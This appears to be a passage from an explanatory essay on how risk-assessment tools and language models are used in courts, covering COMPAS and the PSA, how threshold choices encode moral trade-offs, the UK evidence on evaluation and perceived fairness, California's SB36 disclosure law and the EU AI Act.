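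Of the highest-risk defendants in Bernalillo County, 93% faced no new violent felony charge before trial. Without that figure, the label "highest-risk" makes them sound very dangerous.

Idaho has a partial remedy. According to Bradley, sentencing reports there must in many cases give current reoffending rates for low-, moderate- and high-risk offenders. A judge can then see how often people with a given label reoffend, but not why the cutoff between moderate and high risk was set where it is.

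### Moral choices described as settings

Technical language can hide a choice even in a document that anyone can download. Suppose a developer reports that its threshold "maximises accuracy". If the scores are well calibrated, this means labelling everyone with a risk above 50% as high risk. Under the basic threshold rule, 50% is the right threshold only if a false positive is exactly as bad as a false negative.

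Another common method is to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool labels high risk, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it labels low risk. In a group of N people with base rate p, labelling one more person whose risk is r raises sensitivity by r/(pN) on average and lowers specificity by (1 − r)/((1 − p)N). The gain is larger than the loss when

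r/p > (1 − r)/(1 − p)

which simplifies to r > p. The method therefore sets the threshold at the base rate, whatever that happens to be. If 10% of defendants have a new arrest, the choice of method has these consequences:

| Description in the report | Threshold | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximises accuracy" | 50% | The two errors are equally bad |
| "Maximises sensitivity plus specificity" | 10% | A missed arrest is nine times as bad as a needless high-risk label |
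| "Flags the riskiest fifth" | Whatever risk separates that fifth from the rest | The balance depends on who else the police arrest |

A defendant with a 30% risk is low risk under the first method and high risk under the second. Each label depends on a judgment about how many harmless people a court may jail, but that is not obvious from the label.

The word "norming" caused a similar problem in the Loomis case. Loomis suspected that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS asks everyone the same questions and compares each person with a "norming" group of the same sex. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers, and their total is higher than 60% of men's totals and 80% of women's. On a ten-point scale based on those rankings, he would score 7 (medium) and she would score 9 (high), although women reoffend less often. If COMPAS counted being male as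 a risk factor, her score would be lower than his. Bradley accepted the use of sex because it promotes accuracy, but did not establish which method COMPAS uses.

Language models can shape a judge's decision even when they are reassuringly labelled "assistive". Sargeant notes that UK policy and judicial guidance treat assistive AI as less risky than AI that decides. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, training materials encourage judges to use AI for case outlines and summaries of the evidence, and the software can also list the issues in dispute. Identifying those issues is part of judging. If the list omits an asylum seeker's argument about a medical report, the judge may write a careful ruling that never addresses it.

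### Few tools have a public evaluation

Independent testing could reveal what a supplier or court has not explained. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system and found public evaluations of only seven. Of the 27 tools in regular use, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, all on government tools, academics carried out another three, and a vendor commissioned one. Unpublished evaluations may exist, but the public cannot learn from them. Sargeant's review mainly covers civil, family and administrative justice, so these figures do not apply to criminal risk scores such as COMPAS, which researchers have studied far more.

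Researchers have also focused on the questions that matter most to the people running the system. Of 48 UK studies Sargeant examined, 31 were mainly about efficiency and effectiveness, including speed and accuracy. Ten were mainly about trust, legitimacy and other social effects, and six about the experiences and outcomes of people with legal problems. None looked at what happened to someone whose case had gone through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

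Even the time savings are uncertain, because evaluators often rely on what staff report. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade reported saving time on individual tasks with Microsoft Copilot, but an evaluation found no evidence that the department as a whole became more productive.

A Home Office pilot shows how an evaluation can leave the main fairness question open. Staff who decide asylum claims tried one tool that summarises interviews and another that searches policy documents. The output was reportedly inaccurate in about 9% of cases. The pilot included too few cases to check whether errors were more common for particular groups, and the Home Office has not published its equality assessments. A 9% error rate might be tolerable if the mistakes were trivial and evenly spread, but if most of them affected speakers of one language, those applicants could lose valid claims.

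### What people think of AI in a tribunal

The best UK evidence on perceived fairness comes from two experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), which Sargeant describes. Participants were sampled to resemble the UK population and did not need to have been through a tribunal. Each read about an appeal in the part of the tribunal system that hears disputes about social security and similar support, and was randomly assigned a version with or without AI. The AI summarised the documents in one experiment (1,186 participants) and the hearing in the other (1,242 participants).

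| Statement about the process | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document summaries: it ensured fairness | 57.9% agreed | 21.7% agreed |
| Document summaries: the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% strongly agreed | 7.5% strongly agreed |
| Hearing summaries: it ensured fairness | 23.3% agreed | 14.5% agreed |
| Hearing summaries: the judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% agreed | 19.0% agreed |

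The fairness ratings without AI differ so much between the two experiments that only comparisons within each experiment are informative. In both, ratings were clearly lower with AI. Many participants saw the software as a shortcut that did not fit a judge's role. Someone who has waited a year for a real hearing might care more about getting a decision soon, which a written description cannot capture.

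The reaction is not universal. In a nationally representative survey of 2,246 people in Kenya, participants considered a judge's decision about equally legitimate whether a human or an AI law clerk supplied the legal analysis. Sargeant suggests that how much people trust existing institutions, or how the experiments were worded, may explain the difference.

The UK results give courts a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because a tribunal that tells people about its AI summaries may seem less fair than one that uses the same software without telling them. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be patchy, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

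### Is an algorithm easier to inspect than a judge?

Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test that statement, because the judge had already seen the scores when deciding the sentence.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. People who discriminate can hide their reasons or be unaware of them. An algorithm's developers have to specify the outcome it predicts, the data it learns from and the facts it may use. Investigators can examine those choices and run the algorithm again with one fact changed. With access to COMPAS, an expert could have quickly settled the dispute over its use of sex by entering Loomis's answers twice, once as a man and once as a woman.

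The argument depends on proper regulation, including access to the right records. Different kinds of access answer different questions:

| What outsiders can use | What they can find out | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Past scores and later court records | Error rates and calibration for each group | How much each fact counts |
| The tool itself, to run on invented cases | How the score changes when one fact changes | Why the developers included that fact |
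| The full list of inputs and weights | Exactly how a score arises | Which other designs the developers rejected |
| Training data, code and design records | How the developers chose the target, inputs and sample, and whether an equally accurate model would have had smaller disparities | Whether the choices were right |

ProPublica could show that false positive rates differed by race, but it could not explain why because it had no access to the formula.

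The comparison is somewhat unfair to judges. Researchers can also study patterns in judges' decisions, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, and judges have to give reasons, which a higher court can reject. The argument is persuasive for a tool that investigators can inspect and rerun. It gives little support to COMPAS as Wisconsin's courts used it, because the formula was secret and the judge still made the final decision privately.

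Language models are harder to inspect than risk scores. Even a complete list of a model's internal numbers would not give a defendant a readable explanation. As Sargeant notes, outsiders can test commercial models only by observing how they behave, for example by changing a name in a case file and comparing the answers. To repeat such a test on a real case, a court would have to save the prompt, the documents, the output and the exact version of the model. If the supplier later withdraws that version, nobody can test what it would have written about a different person, even with those records.

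### What the PSA's published points do not explain

The PSA's point tables are published, so anyone can work out how much the pending charge raised the score of Daniel, the invented shoplifter, but nobody outside the company could do the same for COMPAS.

The tables show that a pending charge adds three points, and the odds ratios behind them show why the number is three. Readers can't learn from either why a court should count an unproven accusation, or why the designers chose to predict arrests that may never lead to a conviction. If the designers had predicted convictions instead, a pending charge might have added a different number of points.

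Similarly, a defendant can see that the extra points for youth stop at age 23, but he cannot tell from the table whether anyone considered that youth also reduces blame, or what they concluded.

Publishing the weights still matters, because without them these objections would be guesswork. But a county that adopts the PSA for its transparency still needs its own reasons for accepting the target, the inputs and the thresholds, because transparency only shows what the tool does.

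### California's disclosure law

California's *SB36* (2019) added Section 1320.35 to the state's Penal Code. The section requires agencies that score defendants before trial to publish every item in their tool, along with its scoring and weights, and any validation studies. Before choosing a tool, agencies must check that they will be able to publish this information, which effectively rules out any product whose maker won't disclose its weights.

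The law also requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, using local data if available. They must check the tools' accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. Each year, the state's Judicial Council must report risk levels and predictive accuracy by race and gender, and how often judges depart from the tools' recommendations. The last figure is especially useful because a tool that judges usually ignore has very different effects from one they usually follow.

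Officials have done much of what the law requires. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, validation reports cover four tools, including the PSA and the pretrial version of Ohio's tool. The council has also continued to publish the annual data (Judicial Council of California, 2024). The law has produced information that defendants in Wisconsin could not get in 2016.

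Whether the information has changed any decisions is less clear. The statute also required recommendations for reducing bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) made four general ones and left each pilot county to work out its own strategy. Some pilot counties switched tools, but the Council does not link the switches to the validation studies' findings.

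The statute's larger gap is that it does not define bias. In the invented county with two groups, the same tool would pass a test of predictive parity and fail one of error rate balance. The California Legislature did not specify which test counts, and it did not require agencies to explain which they prefer or to give reasons for the target, the inputs or the balance between errors. The statute covers only pretrial risk assessment, so a judge who uses a language model to prepare a criminal sentence has no duties under it.

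### Rules for courts that use language models

The European Union's AI Act covers language models as well as risk scores. The text adopted in 2024 classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document their main design choices and the reasons for them, including what the system is designed to optimise.

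This is close to the explanation missing from California's law, which lets Californians see the weights but not the reasons for them. The European text requires the supplier to write down the reasons, but the full documentation is for regulators rather than the public. A defendant would have to rely on a regulator to notice a questionable moral choice in a technical file and object to it.

Some judges disclose their use of AI voluntarily. In the English tax ruling mentioned at the start, Judge Christopher McNall used AI to summarise documents. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he checked the summaries for accuracy, did not use AI for legal research and took full responsibility for the decision. A statement like this lets the parties ask questions, but they would need to see the summaries to check whether their best point was left out.

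By contrast, members of the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal "do not use AI to write decisions or analyze evidence", according to a practice direction quoted in Slaw's *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?*. If they follow the rule, the parties do not have to wonder what a model left out, but the tribunal gives up any time AI might save. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a member could paste evidence into a chatbot at home without leaving a trace in the decision.

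### Stating the choice openly

Eaglin found that developers design risk scores without guidance from the law, and wants more public accountability for how they build them. Disclosure after the purchase is too late for that, so a legislature or an elected county board would have to debate what the score predicts, which data it uses and which errors are acceptable while it could still change those choices.

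Officials who had made those choices could publish them in ordinary language. For the invented county, the statement might read:

> We predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. We label people high risk when their chance of arrest is above 40%, which means we consider labeling someone who is not arrested again two-thirds as bad as failing to label someone who is. In both groups, 60% of the people we label high risk are arrested again. Among people who are not arrested again, we wrongly label 40% of Group A and 17% of Group B. We accept this difference because we want the label to mean the same thing for everyone.

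A resident of Group A could object to the last two sentences without knowing any statistics. A victims' organisation might object to the second. The county could calculate most of the figures from data that Californian agencies already collect, so the main difficulty would be political, because someone would have to defend the choices in public.

Such a statement could also become boilerplate that nobody reads. Sargeant describes an American study by Margaret Hagan in which 15 adults used Google's Bard chatbot to respond to an invented eviction notice. They largely ignored or resisted warnings about its limits, and their trust in it rose even though some of its answers were wrong. Judges have more training and responsibility than these participants, but the result is a reason to test warnings and statements before relying on them.

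A court could run that test much as Dane County tested the PSA. It could randomly assign cases so that judges see a "high risk" label alone, the label with its probability, or the label with a full statement of the county's choices, and then compare their decisions. Finding out whether the public uses such statements would take longer. One sign would be a county board changing a threshold after residents objected to it.
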